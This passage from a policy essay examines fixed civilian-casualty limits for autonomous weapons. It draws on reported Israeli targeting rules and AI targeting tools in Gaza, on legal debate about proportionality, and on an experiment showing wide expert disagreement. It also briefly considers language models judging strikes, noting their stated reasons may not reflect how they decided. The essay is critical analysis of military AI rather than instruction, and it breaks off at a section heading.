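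The military acknowledges that its rules of engagement changed. A senior officer, speaking anonymously, told the reporters that commanders believed Israel faced an existential threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon. In its official statement, the military called the conflict "unprecedented" and cited the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. The threat matters legally because stopping a fighter who is about to attack has more military value than killing him when he poses no immediate danger. But the wider target list also included lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds, and it is hard to see why each of them justified the same risk to civilians as a fighter heading for the border.

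Later changes tightened the rule for some targets:

| Date | Reported rule | Basis given by Kingsley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilian deaths per strike | Order from the military leadership |
| 8 October | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day | Order from the high command |
| Two days later | No daily cap | No document specified |
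| 5 November | Special permission needed to endanger more than ten civilians when the target is a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat to Israeli infantry | Decree from the military leadership |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed for nearly all strikes that deadly, except on the most senior Hamas commanders | No document specified |

Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten civilians or fewer, which was far more than the pre-war norm.

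The daily cap was the only reported rule that counted civilians across strikes. If every strike had used its full allowance of 20 civilians, 25 strikes would have reached the cap. Military officials described the cap as a precaution. Schmitt, the law professor who had proposed giving autonomous weapons a base limit for each type of target, told the reporters that mid-ranking officers might instead read it as a quota to fill. After the cap was removed, officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

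The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine remember different limits for a junior militant in the first weeks. One said 20, and another, a senior officer whom the magazine calls B., said 15. B. said the limit fell to five after a week, "which made it really difficult for us to attack", because a whole family at home would rule out the strike. He said his superiors then raised it again. B.'s account does not fit the sequence of orders above, though particular units may have had stricter limits for a time. If he is right, commanders raised the limit after it had begun to prevent strikes, as a limit is meant to. However, this is one officer's recollection, and no published order confirms it.

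### Limits for senior commanders

The numbers were much higher for senior targets. Four Israeli officers involved in target selection told Kingsley and colleagues that senior generals, or sometimes political leaders, occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them gave the strike on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, as an example. The monitoring group Airwars estimates that at least 125 other people died in that strike.

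+972 Magazine reports similar figures. B. said those involved in a December 2023 strike on a battalion commander knew they would kill over 100 civilians. Another source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander. A local resident recalled people pulling out around 50 bodies on the first day and searching the rubble for five days. None of these figures is a final death toll, so they cannot show whether the alleged estimate was accurate.

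The highest alleged figure comes from *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Rachel Szor and Yuval Abraham, who also wrote the Lavender investigation. Its title abbreviates the Hebrew for "collateral damage". One of its 24 anonymous military interviewees says commanders approved a risk of 500 civilian deaths for a single target. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that the military denies ever planning, approving or carrying out a strike with an expected toll near that figure. The military says intelligence staff often see only the early stages of planning and can mistake a preliminary estimate for a final decision. The film-makers reply that some of their sources took part in final authorisations, and say they checked testimony against classified documents.

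The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film's only support for the figure is one interviewee, and that its makers did not ask the military to respond before release. The claim of 500 is therefore much weaker than the claim of 20, which appears in an order. The film also does not independently confirm the magazine's earlier reporting, since Abraham worked on both.

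### Whether officers still weighed each strike

The most important dispute is over what the limit of 20 meant. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army treated it as permission to strike, applying the same number to every suspected junior militant, whatever his rank or importance, without weighing the value of killing him against the expected harm. "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist," said an officer called A.

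The military told the magazine that it assesses each target individually and does not attack when the expected harm is excessive. In its reply to *NAZA*, it said that the numerical thresholds determined how senior an officer had to be to approve a strike, and that this officer still had to judge proportionality. If that is so, the thresholds worked much like the American cut-off value.

The order of 7 October is compatible with both accounts, because it gave officers authority but is not evidence of how they used it. Even on the military's account, raising the threshold meant that a mid-ranking officer could now accept 18 expected deaths without asking anyone more senior, unless the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or clinic. The pace of targeting also made careful judgement harder. Five officers told Kingsley and colleagues that the military encouraged many intelligence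 officers to propose a certain number of targets each day.

The limit also did not ensure that officers took precautions. In 2014 the air force warned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, by telephone and then dropped a small projectile on his roof. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 a one-ton bomb struck his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. Gaza health records list him, 20 relatives and at least one neighbour among the dead. The military confirmed only that its target was a member of Islamic Jihad. The 2014 warning had let al-Najjar escape, so there was a military reason to omit one in 2023. But the new orders had made such warnings optional at the same time as they raised the number of deaths that officers could accept.

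### Software that supplied the targets

The army needed many more targets once it decided to attack low-ranking fighters. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley and colleagues that the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. Software called the Gospel proposed buildings as targets, and a system called Lavender proposed people.

Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said that in a 2021 operation a machine produced 100 targets in a day, whereas 50 a year had been produced before. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that these are rates of nomination, not of airstrikes. The military says that the Gospel has helped reduce civilian casualties, but critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) call this unproven at best. The military also says that analysts must investigate each suggestion independently and that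 its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes".

According to +972 Magazine, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The software learns the traits of known members and searches for those traits in everyone else. Somebody then sets a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets. B. said the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, and that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold".

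The sources said the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. Among 37,000 people, a 10 per cent error rate would mean 3,700 wrong identifications. The real number could be higher, because lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them. One source also said the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to select others like them.

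A wrong identification also makes the casualty estimate wrong. Suppose Lavender wrongly marks a civil defence worker as a militant, and he lives with nine relatives. The estimate would be nine civilians, within a limit of 20, but the strike would endanger ten civilians for no military advantage.

The military denied having a kill list or using AI to incriminate people. It later described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The system it denied using and the one it described may be more alike than they seem. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) explains that software can compile a database by sorting people according to criteria its users chose, and that broad criteria tell an analyst little about whether someone is a lawful target. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, an interview about their June 2026 paper on Lavender, the legal researcher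 Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak also distinguish Lavender from a weapon, placing it at an early stage of targeting, with other systems and forces carrying out the later stages.

### Twenty seconds and the family home

B. told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the voice on the phone was a man's. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The strike was still subject to a separate check of civilian harm, so the 20 seconds spent on the target's identity do not measure how long anyone spent on proportionality.

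The military insists that an analyst had to verify every target independently, but practice seems to have varied. Some officers told Kingsley and colleagues that they confirmed that someone was a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's armed wing, but three said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

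Another program, "Where's Daddy?", followed marked people and alerted an officer when they entered their homes. The magazine's sources said the army preferred to attack there because its surveillance systems could easily link each person to a house. One of them said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The military answered that Hamas puts its fighters among civilians and uses the civilians as human shields. The sources partly agreed, describing tunnels under hospitals and schools, but said many of the homes had no military activity in them.

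The number of people near a target depends on when the attacker chooses to strike. With a casualty limit of zero, an officer who finds a militant at home with his family has to wait until the militant is alone, whereas with a limit of 20, the officer can wait for him to come home, where he is easiest to find. A higher limit therefore permits more harm in a given situation and also lets attackers choose situations in which more people are present.

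### Estimating who was in a house

In earlier campaigns, intelligence staff often watched a building to find out who was inside. In this war, 17 soldiers and officials told Kingsley and colleagues, officers without better data routinely used a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. From this it estimated what share of the residents remained, and officers applied that share to each building:

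estimated occupants = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents thought to remain

If half the neighbourhood appeared to have left, a house that once held ten people would count as holding five. The pre-war figures may also have been out of date. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis of the method, reports that Human Rights Watch found Israeli military data online whose population figures matched a ten-year-old census.

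Children without phones are less of a problem for this formula than for a direct count of phones, because they can still appear among the pre-war residents. But its estimate for a house can be wrong when people without phones stay while phone owners leave, or when those who remain crowd together. On a hypothetical street, ten houses each held ten people before the war. Half of the residents flee, and the other 50 gather in two of the houses, with 25 in each. The formula estimates five people in every house. Its total for the street is right, but even a casualty limit of five would allow a strike on either of the houses holding 25 people.

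Just Security compares the method with the Allies' use of serial numbers to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. The Allies estimated 246 tanks a month, and the true figure was 245. The comparison shows that statistics can estimate a total very accurately, but a strike depends on the number of people in one house.

On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen relatives had lived there before the war, but two surviving brothers told Kingsley and colleagues that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. Most neighbours had fled, so the model's estimate would have been only a handful of people. Even if nobody in the area had left, the estimate would have started from 16, below the limit of 20. The reporters reconstructed the model's output and did not obtain the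 estimate that officers used.

A source told +972 Magazine that the model "was not connected to reality". But in the magazine's earlier investigation of the Gospel (copy at lem.monster), another source said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." The two sources may have worked with different files or at different times. Some officers may also have trusted precise figures more than the data justified.

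Officers had better ways to estimate how many civilians were near a target. They could listen through the target's phone to learn who was with him, or trace the phones of a building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said there were often too many targets to do this for low-ranking militants. The large number of targets therefore made the estimates less accurate.

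The military did not answer the New York Times's questions about the model, but said that its methods in general comply with the law. Just Security suggests the military could argue that nothing better was feasible early in the war and that a rough estimate was better than none. That defence is plausible for the first days but much weaker from November, when, according to two US military officials, senior American special operations officers were repeatedly warning their Israeli counterparts about the model. Internal Israeli assessments show that air force analysts were also urging colleagues to use drones to check for civilians, and that little happened for at least several weeks.

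### Hours between the estimate and the bomb

Eight officers told Kingsley and colleagues that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was and who was with him. The strike killed two women. The target had already left, according to two people familiar with the attack, one of them an official.

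An intelligence source told +972 Magazine about a similar case. The target was at home at 8 p.m., but he had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building.

In both cases the old information was wrong about the target as well as the people at risk, so a new headcount alone might not have prevented either strike. The air force was supposed to recheck its estimates of civilian presence but did not always do so.

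### What the closed records leave unknown

The military rarely collected the information needed to test its estimates. Eleven officers involved in target selection told Kingsley and colleagues that reviews after strikes seldom tried to count dead civilians. +972 Magazine's sources said that, to save time, the army had dropped its usual check on who had died in strikes on junior militants. Without those counts, nobody could calculate how often the model was wrong or whether a lower limit would have compensated for its errors. Just Security argues that failing to run such checks breached the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, although it accepts that no treaty expressly requires them.

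The effect of the higher limit on the death toll is also hard to isolate. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere. But the military had also widened its target list, mostly stopped giving warning shots and relied heavily on large bombs. It was also conserving ammunition when it later tightened the limits. Average monthly use fell from nearly 15,000 munitions in October and November 2023 to under 2,500 between February and May 2024, so deaths would probably have fallen even under the higher limit.

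Official investigations have made little of this public. By December 2024 a military panel was examining hundreds of strikes, and nobody had faced charges. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* cites a later +972 investigation as saying that the military had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of strikes. TRT Haber is Turkey's state broadcaster, and its report is openly hostile to Israel.

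The most useful missing figure is the number of strikes that officers refused as excessive even though the estimate was within the limit. Many such refusals would support the military's claim that officers judged each case. If there were almost none across thousands of proposed strikes on low-ranking fighters, it would be hard to believe that the limit was anything but permission to strike.

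## Whether a fixed rule can replace judgement in context

In Gaza the main dispute was over whether officers still judged each strike once the estimate was within the limit. A weapon that acts alone makes no such judgement, so its programmed limit has to serve as a substitute. Suppose the weapon counts four civilians beside a rocket launcher whose crew is about to fire, and later four beside a parked army truck. A single limit would either allow both strikes or forbid both, though few people would treat the two targets alike. Critics of autonomous weapons have given several reasons why no rule written in advance could reliably distinguish such cases.

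### Lives and tanks have no common unit

Civilian harm and military advantage are different kinds of thing, so it is hard to say when the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes two lawyers on the problem. Jarna Petman rejects any fixed exchange rate, such as one civilian death for an enemy soldier, two for a unit commander and three for a tank, because she thinks harm and advantage can be weighed only case by case. Jeroen van den Boogaard imagines comparing the loss of vital civilian infrastructure with the destruction of one tank and four soldiers. Heller generally defends autonomous weapons, but he largely accepts this objection. He grants that people cannot always quantify both, and that any attempt to do so involves value judgements.

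Elliot Winter, whom Heller also cites, proposes measuring both harm and advantage in lives. The harm would be the deaths and injuries an attack causes, and the advantage would be those it prevents.

Measuring military advantage in lives saved makes some strikes easier to compare, but it doesn't settle when the harm is excessive. Someone still has to choose a ratio, such as one or two civilian deaths for each life saved, and decide whether a soldier's life saved counts for as much as a civilian's life lost. Some advantages are also very hard to convert into lives. Capturing a bridge might save thousands of people by ending a war sooner, or lead to thousands of deaths by encouraging a failed offensive, and nobody can know which at the time.

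The Israeli legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer also favours translating military advantage into lives where possible. In a comment published with *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), he adds a test that needs no common unit. Planners should ask how many of their own civilians' deaths they would consider justified if the enemy attacked for a similar advantage. Before setting a limit of four for trucks, they would ask whether the enemy could fairly kill four of their own civilians to destroy one truck, and most would probably choose a lower number.

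The lack of a common unit is a much bigger problem for a limit that permits attacks than for one that forbids them, because with the second kind a person still does the weighing before launch.

### A target's value depends on the plan and the hour

A judgement made before launch can go out of date. Even supporters of autonomous weapons consider military advantage the hardest part of the test for a machine. Heller quotes Schmitt, who doubts that anyone will soon be able to program a robust assessment of advantage, because modern battles are complex and change quickly. Marco Sassòli, another lawyer, expects assessing advantage to be harder for a machine than estimating the risk to civilians.

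The difficulty is partly that a strike's military advantage can depend on the wider operation, as *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, also notes. A parked truck may be one of hundreds or the last one able to bring shells to a battery, and it looks the same from above either way.

Heller replies that people have the same problem. A cruise missile can take up to 15 minutes to reach its target, and civilians may arrive in the meantime. The comparison is fair for short flights but weak for a weapon that circles for hours. Suppose that each hour there is a 10 per cent chance that something makes the commander's valuation wrong. The chance that it is wrong is about 3 per cent after 15 minutes and about 57 per cent (1 − 0.9⁸) after eight hours.

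A commander can therefore fix the advantage before launch for a known target and a short period, as Zając proposes. The longer the weapon searches, and the more kinds of target it may attack, the less the commander's judgement applies to the eventual strike.

### Four civilians by a launcher and by a truck

A headcount of nearby civilians omits how many lives a strike would save, as the launcher and the truck show. Suppose each of the four civilians has a 0.5 chance of dying in either strike, so each strike would kill two civilians on average. The launcher's salvo would kill six soldiers at a nearby base, and a strike has an 80 per cent chance of arriving in time, so striking the launcher would save 4.8 lives on average. The truck is empty, and planners guess that destroying it would save 0.1 lives by slightly reducing enemy supplies.

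| | Launcher about to fire | Parked truck |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians counted | 4 | 4 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected lives saved | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Civilian deaths per life saved | about 0.4 | 20 |

On Winter's scale, the strike on the truck is almost fifty times worse. A rule that allowed one civilian death per life saved would distinguish the two cases, but a limit on headcount or expected casualties cannot.

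The invented figures also leave out a legal problem. If the rockets were aimed at a town instead of a base, the strike would save civilians, and it isn't obvious that saving them counts as a "military" advantage. An ICRC expert meeting on proportionality devoted a session to whether the protection of forces and civilians is relevant to the test. Whoever programs the exchange rate has to take a position on that question too.

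Suppose the launcher fires thirty seconds before the weapon arrives. The same four people are standing beside the same vehicle, but the strike can now prevent only later salvos. If that saves one life on average, the strike kills two civilians for each life it saves. If the truck also turns out to be carrying rockets, destroying it is worth more, but the explosion could kill people well outside the circle in which the weapon counted people.

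The most useful difference between the two targets may be how long an attacker can wait. The truck will probably still be there in twenty minutes, so a weapon with a limit of zero can circle until the four people leave, and little is lost by the delay. If the weapon waits at the launcher, the launcher will fire. A limit that low breaks no law, but in this case it prevents 2.0 expected civilian deaths and leads to the deaths of 4.8 soldiers.

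Planners could write a rule with two limits, four for a launcher about to fire and zero for a truck. The rule would work only if the weapon could detect when a launcher was about to fire. A launcher's tubes might be raised because the crew is preparing a salvo, has just fired one or is making repairs. If only a quarter of launchers with raised tubes are about to fire, and strikes on the others save nobody, a strike saves 1.2 lives on average but is still expected to kill 2.0 civilians. The right limit then depends on how often enemy crews leave their tubes raised when they are not about to fire, which they can change once they work out the rule.

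### Situations nobody wrote down

A programmer who anticipates many situations will still miss some. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch argued that a small change in the facts can change which response is lawful, and that nobody could program a robot in advance for the unlimited number of situations it might meet.

The organisation illustrated the need for human understanding with two children playing with toy guns close to a soldier. Their frightened mother runs towards them, shouting at them to stop. The soldier could understand her fear and recognise the game, while a weapon might detect only someone running and two armed people. Heller answers that telling a toy gun from a real one is object recognition, which machines do well. He concedes that a person would understand the scene better if the toys looked completely real, but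 adds that a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently watched a friend die might easily shoot the children too.

The example concerns distinction, since the danger is that someone mistakes children for fighters. A comparable unforeseen case for a casualty limit might be a short local truce, in which both sides stop firing so that medics can collect the wounded, and the enemy sends a truck to carry them. The weapon counts three people beside an army truck, and its limit is four, so the limit permits an attack. A pilot who had heard about the truce would not attack, and even one who had not might wonder why nobody was taking cover.

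Supporters of autonomous weapons often reply that a rule doesn't need an answer for every situation if its default is to hold fire. Reason's *Killer Robots*, a magazine article responding to Human Rights Watch, suggests a conservative design with the principle "When in doubt, don't attack." That would help if the weapon flagged the situation as doubtful, but in the truce it does not, because the count of three is below the limit of four and nothing in the program marks the scene as unusual.

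A better version of the reply would have programmers list the few situations in which the weapon may attack, since they cannot list every situation in which it should hold fire. One such situation might be a tank moving through a mapped area in daylight with no unrecognised vehicle nearby. The weapon would hold fire in all other situations, including the truce. In a town it would rarely attack, because a street almost always contains something that isn't on the list.

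### Keeping the weapon away from civilians

Planners can also avoid most of these surprises by using the weapon only where there are few or no civilians, much as in Zając's most cautious proposal. Heller cites Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, who make the same point about missile defence and attacks on submarines.

Ramos, the former Ranger who opposes removing people from lethal decisions, accepts much of this. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. He objects to using them in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. So the two sides disagree mainly about inhabited places, which are also where a casualty limit above zero would matter.

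Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, gives a legal reason for confining the weapons in this way. He argues that the law of distinction mainly regulates how commanders use weapons. It can restrict when and where a commander deploys an autonomous weapon, but it cannot justify banning all existing or near-future ones. On the same reasoning, proportionality is a condition that the commander must satisfy. Wood's argument is mainly about distinction and does not depend on a weapon being able to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. It therefore supports careful deployment, but not a casualty limit as a substitute for the commander's judgement.

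Heller goes further. He expects greater accuracy to eventually give autonomous weapons a significant advantage over soldiers in proportionality, even in close urban fighting, because more accurate attacks cause less incidental harm. He discusses the short film *Slaughterbots*, in which a tiny drone kills a man with three grams of explosive. He argues that if such weapons attack only military objectives, their use will always be proportionate because the expected civilian harm is zero.

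That conclusion depends on a very small warhead that never misses. Three grams of explosive will not destroy a rocket launcher, and a warhead large enough to do so would endanger the four people beside it, however accurately it lands. Accuracy also does not protect a civilian whom the software has mistaken for the target. Where small warheads are effective, though, Heller has a good point, because reducing the harm makes the weighing easier for both people and machines.

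He also thinks proportionality is easy to assess for a target as important as Osama bin Laden, because only massive civilian harm would be excessive. A weapon would still need a number for "massive". The Israeli strike on the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari shows how much harm attackers may accept for a target they consider important enough.

### The same count at a school, a barracks and a hospital

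Four people outside a barracks are probably soldiers, so there may be no civilians to weigh. Four people outside a school may be children. At a hospital, they may be patients who cannot run, or surgeons whose deaths would lead to other deaths. Hospitals and their staff also have special legal protection regardless of how many people are there.

Provost and Wijenayake (2024) argue in *Collateral kids* that harm to a child should weigh more than harm to an adult. A program could apply this by counting each child as two people. With a limit of five, it would then forbid a strike near four children, who count as eight, but allow one near four adults. Estimating ages from the air would be difficult, and the weighting could also put more adults at risk. If planners raised the limit to eight because the weighting ruled out too many strikes, the weapon could attack near up to eight adults instead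 of five.

Planners can answer part of the objection by setting different limits for different places. US analysts already use separate population densities for schools and hospitals at different times of day. A weapon could store a map with a limit of zero around schools and hospitals, so it would not have to recognise them from the air.

But maps go out of date. Displaced families may be living in an abandoned barracks, and soldiers may have moved into a school. As with limits that change with the target, the safer design would let the software lower a place's limit but require a person to raise it. The software would lower the limit for the barracks as soon as it detected signs of families, but would only report signs of soldiers in the school. An enemy could exploit this by putting a command post in the school. The design would leave this possible because wrongly removing a school's protection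 could kill many children.

### A person who answers for the decision

Some critics would object even to a rule that handled every case correctly. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, thought that for each use of force "a human being should decide afresh whether to cross that threshold". Otherwise, he argued, killing becomes a mechanical process, even if the machine is more accurate than a person. The ICRC argues on more legal grounds that the duties in the law of war fall on people, who cannot transfer them to a machine.

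Heller replies that an autonomous weapon does not decide anything. It follows targeting rules that people programmed, so when it kills, those people have decided to kill. He is right that somebody is responsible and that the machine has no will of its own. But a decision about a class of strikes is different from a decision about one of them. The officer who set a limit of four judged that four civilian deaths would be acceptable for destroying a launcher, or launchers generally, but nobody judged that the deaths of these particular four people were acceptable for destroying this one.

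Ramos's experience shows both the argument's appeal and its limits. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

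The incident was not a proportionality decision, and it does little to show that people judge targets better than machines. A program that fired whenever three sources agreed would have made the same mistake. Ramos says that AI comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. But a program could not have accepted responsibility afterwards, as he did. That is a reason to want an identifiable person responsible for each strike, but it doesn't show that the person will be right more often.

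### How far experts agree

Heller argues that there is no reason to think soldiers assess proportionality better than machines, partly because the standard is ambiguous. Proportionality judgements have no known right answers, so researchers cannot score them for accuracy. *Unreliable Protection*, an experiment by De Wijze, Statman and colleagues published in the European Journal of International Law (2020), instead tested whether experts agree with each other, whether they respond to the value of the target, and whether irrelevant details sway them.

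The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 US and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. Statman and colleagues describe the procedure in detail in their 2019 Hebrew report. Participants read about two attacks in a war between states, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. They were told that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so that they would judge proportionality alone.

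Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said it was then chose between allowing the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allowing it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, naming a maximum number of deaths, or saying they had no reasoned answer. Some participants first judged an attack that might kill 30 civilians, which let the researchers test whether a number mentioned in passing would influence the answers.

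Academics and officers mostly named a number, while the public's answers were spread fairly evenly across the two extremes and a number. Among people who named one, the answers were:

| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Military officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
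| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

Suppose an attack on the headquarters would probably kill 100 civilians. At least half of the officers who named a number would forbid it, since their maximum was 50 or lower, but at least a quarter would allow even 200 civilian deaths. So whether the attack went ahead could depend on which officer was on duty.

Statman and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the width of the middle half of the answers by the median, and proposed that a reliable group should score no more than 1. For the headquarters, the academics scored 3.6 and the officers 3.4. The researchers chose the cut-off of 1 themselves, but a more generous one would hardly change the result. Separating the participants by nationality improved agreement only a little. Academics from outside the United States came closest to agreement, with 1.15 for the headquarters,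 while American officers scored 5.43. The Americans also tended to name larger numbers. The researchers suggest that people become less sensitive to differences between numbers as the numbers grow, which would widen the spread. Neither the academics' fields nor the officers' combat experience made a real difference.

The experts did better on the other tests. On average, academics and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as one would expect from the law, while the public showed no statistically significant difference. The mention of 30 deaths and the order of the scenarios both influenced the academics, but the researchers found no sign of either effect among the officers.

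The experiment probably overstates how much commanders would disagree in practice. A real commander has intelligence, staff and a known campaign plan, whereas each participant had to imagine how much the headquarters mattered. Kremnitzer attributes some of the spread in answers to these different guesses about the advantage. Researchers could reduce the guesswork in a second experiment by telling every participant exactly what the attack would achieve. Any remaining disagreement would be about how many lives a given advantage is worth.

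### What the disagreement implies for a fixed limit

These results strengthen Heller's comparison. Competent officers often reach very different judgements about the same strike, so a critic can't reject a casualty limit merely because it sometimes differs from a competent officer's judgement. A fixed limit would at least produce the same result for identical strikes.

But consistency doesn't make the number right. The officers' median of 50 for the headquarters shows only that half of them named that number or less, and a majority can be wrong about what is excessive. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, an article about the experiment, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says the missing figure is the coefficient for converting military value into permitted deaths, and adds, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". The software that Kwik and colleagues propose needs that coefficient.

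Human inconsistency also affects the limit itself, because people choose it. If hearing the number 30 can influence academics who study the ethics of war, an old limit in a draft order may influence the officers who set the next limit. And when many officers judge strikes separately, some will be too permissive and others too strict, but if one officer sets the limit for many weapons, any error in it applies to all of them.

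Experts agree about extreme cases. Statman and colleagues conclude that academics and officers can reliably recognise harm that is clearly excessive and harm so small that almost everyone would accept it. Zając relied on this kind of agreement, and it could support a low limit. A limit in the wide disputed range between these extremes would make one side's view the rule.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman suggest that attackers might generally hold back in doubtful cases, but should act on their best judgement if they face a threat to their existence. They acknowledge that holding back can also have morally bad results, such as leaving civilians exposed to enemy attacks. The exception could apply widely, since Israeli commanders reportedly believed they faced an existential threat when they set the limit of 20 civilians, which applied even to strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. By comparison,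 the median officer in the experiment accepted 50 deaths for an enemy's main headquarters.

Amichai Cohen, an Israeli law professor who commented on the results, draws a different lesson. He thinks proportionality protects civilians mainly through the procedure the attacker follows: gathering intelligence, planning to reduce harm, giving warnings where possible, leaving the decision to whoever knows most, and investigating afterwards. Software could check some of these steps more easily than it could judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. For example, it could block an attack if the last image was an hour old, or if nobody had recorded why a warning was impossible. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later paper on the philosophical implications of the experiment, turns to virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who acts. On that approach, a program has no character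 to assess, and the officer who sets the limit matters more than the exact figure.

### Learned models in place of a fixed limit

A machine-learning model might be less crude than a fixed number and more consistent than an officer. Kwik and colleagues would use such a model only to score harm and advantage, but developers could also train one to make the whole decision, using thousands of descriptions of strikes labelled with human judgements. A large language model could work directly from text, such as the mission orders, intelligence reports and a description of the scene. In the case of the launcher and the truck, either kind of model could consider the imminent salvo, the wider plan and the possibility of waiting, even if nobody had written a rule for raised tubes.

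The judgements in the training data would still have to come from people, and the experiment shows how much trouble that could cause. Suppose developers trained a model on the officers' answers. A common training method minimises the average squared error, which pushes the model towards the mean answer. Another minimises the average absolute error, which pushes it towards the median. A few officers named enormous numbers, so the choice makes an extraordinary difference:

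| Officers' answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Main headquarters | 50 | 11,448 |
| Small air base | 50 | 30,888 |

A model trained to match the officers' mean answer would set a limit of more than 11,000 civilian deaths for the headquarters and nearly three times as many for the less important air base. Any competent developer would notice these absurd results and remove the extreme answers or use the median. Doing so would be a decision about how many civilians a weapon may kill, but it might be recorded only as data cleaning. The choice of officers also matters, because a model trained on Americans' answers would probably have higher limits than one trained on Israelis'.

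The sources of a language model's answers would be less obvious if nobody had trained it specifically for the task. Its answers would reflect the enormous body of text it learned from and whatever its developers later did to shape its behaviour. It might be very cautious or permissive about the same case depending on how the case was phrased.

There is little public evidence on how well language models make proportionality judgements. A good test could borrow the experiment's three criteria. Researchers would vary the target's value and check that the permitted harm changed with it. They would then vary irrelevant details, such as the order of the facts or a passing mention of 30 deaths, and check that the permitted harm stayed the same. Agreement would be the least informative criterion for a machine, because a model that always answered 50 would score perfectly on it but be no better than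 a fixed limit of 50.

Such a test would be much easier to run on a model than on officers, who get tired and remember earlier questions. Researchers could give a model ten thousand versions of the launcher case in an afternoon. Passing would not show that the model's numbers were right, and researchers could learn little from written cases about a weapon whose sensors had missed two of the people present.

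The greatest loss in replacing a fixed rule with a learned model would be that people could no longer read the limit. "No more than four people within 50 metres" fits on one line of an order, and an investigator can check whether the weapon obeyed it. The limit implied by a learned model is spread across millions or billions of numerical settings, and testers can only estimate it by trying cases. A language model can produce a reason for its answer, but that reason may not describe how the model reached the answer. The enemy would also gain a new way to interfere, for example by broadcasting false radio messages that make an empty launcher seem about to fire.

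Planners could keep some of the benefits of both by having the weapon attack only if the count was within a fixed, readable limit and the model did not reject the strike. The model could then block the strike on the truck but could never permit one near a hundred people. If it wrongly allowed a strike, the weapon would still have counted at most four people.

This arrangement would sometimes block a strike on a launcher that was about to fire. It would also need regular tests to confirm that the model refused often enough, because a model that never refused would add no protection beyond the fixed limit. Planners who came to trust the model might also raise that limit from four to ten, expecting the model to catch the bad cases. Civilians would then depend on the model, which is the part of the system that nobody can read.

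## Who should set the limit

Experts on the law of war disagree widely about how many civilian deaths a target justifies, so the number in a casualty limit could depend heavily on who chooses it. Within a state, the candidates are the engineer or supplier who writes the software, the commander who launches the weapon, higher command, ministers and the legislature.

### Five candidates

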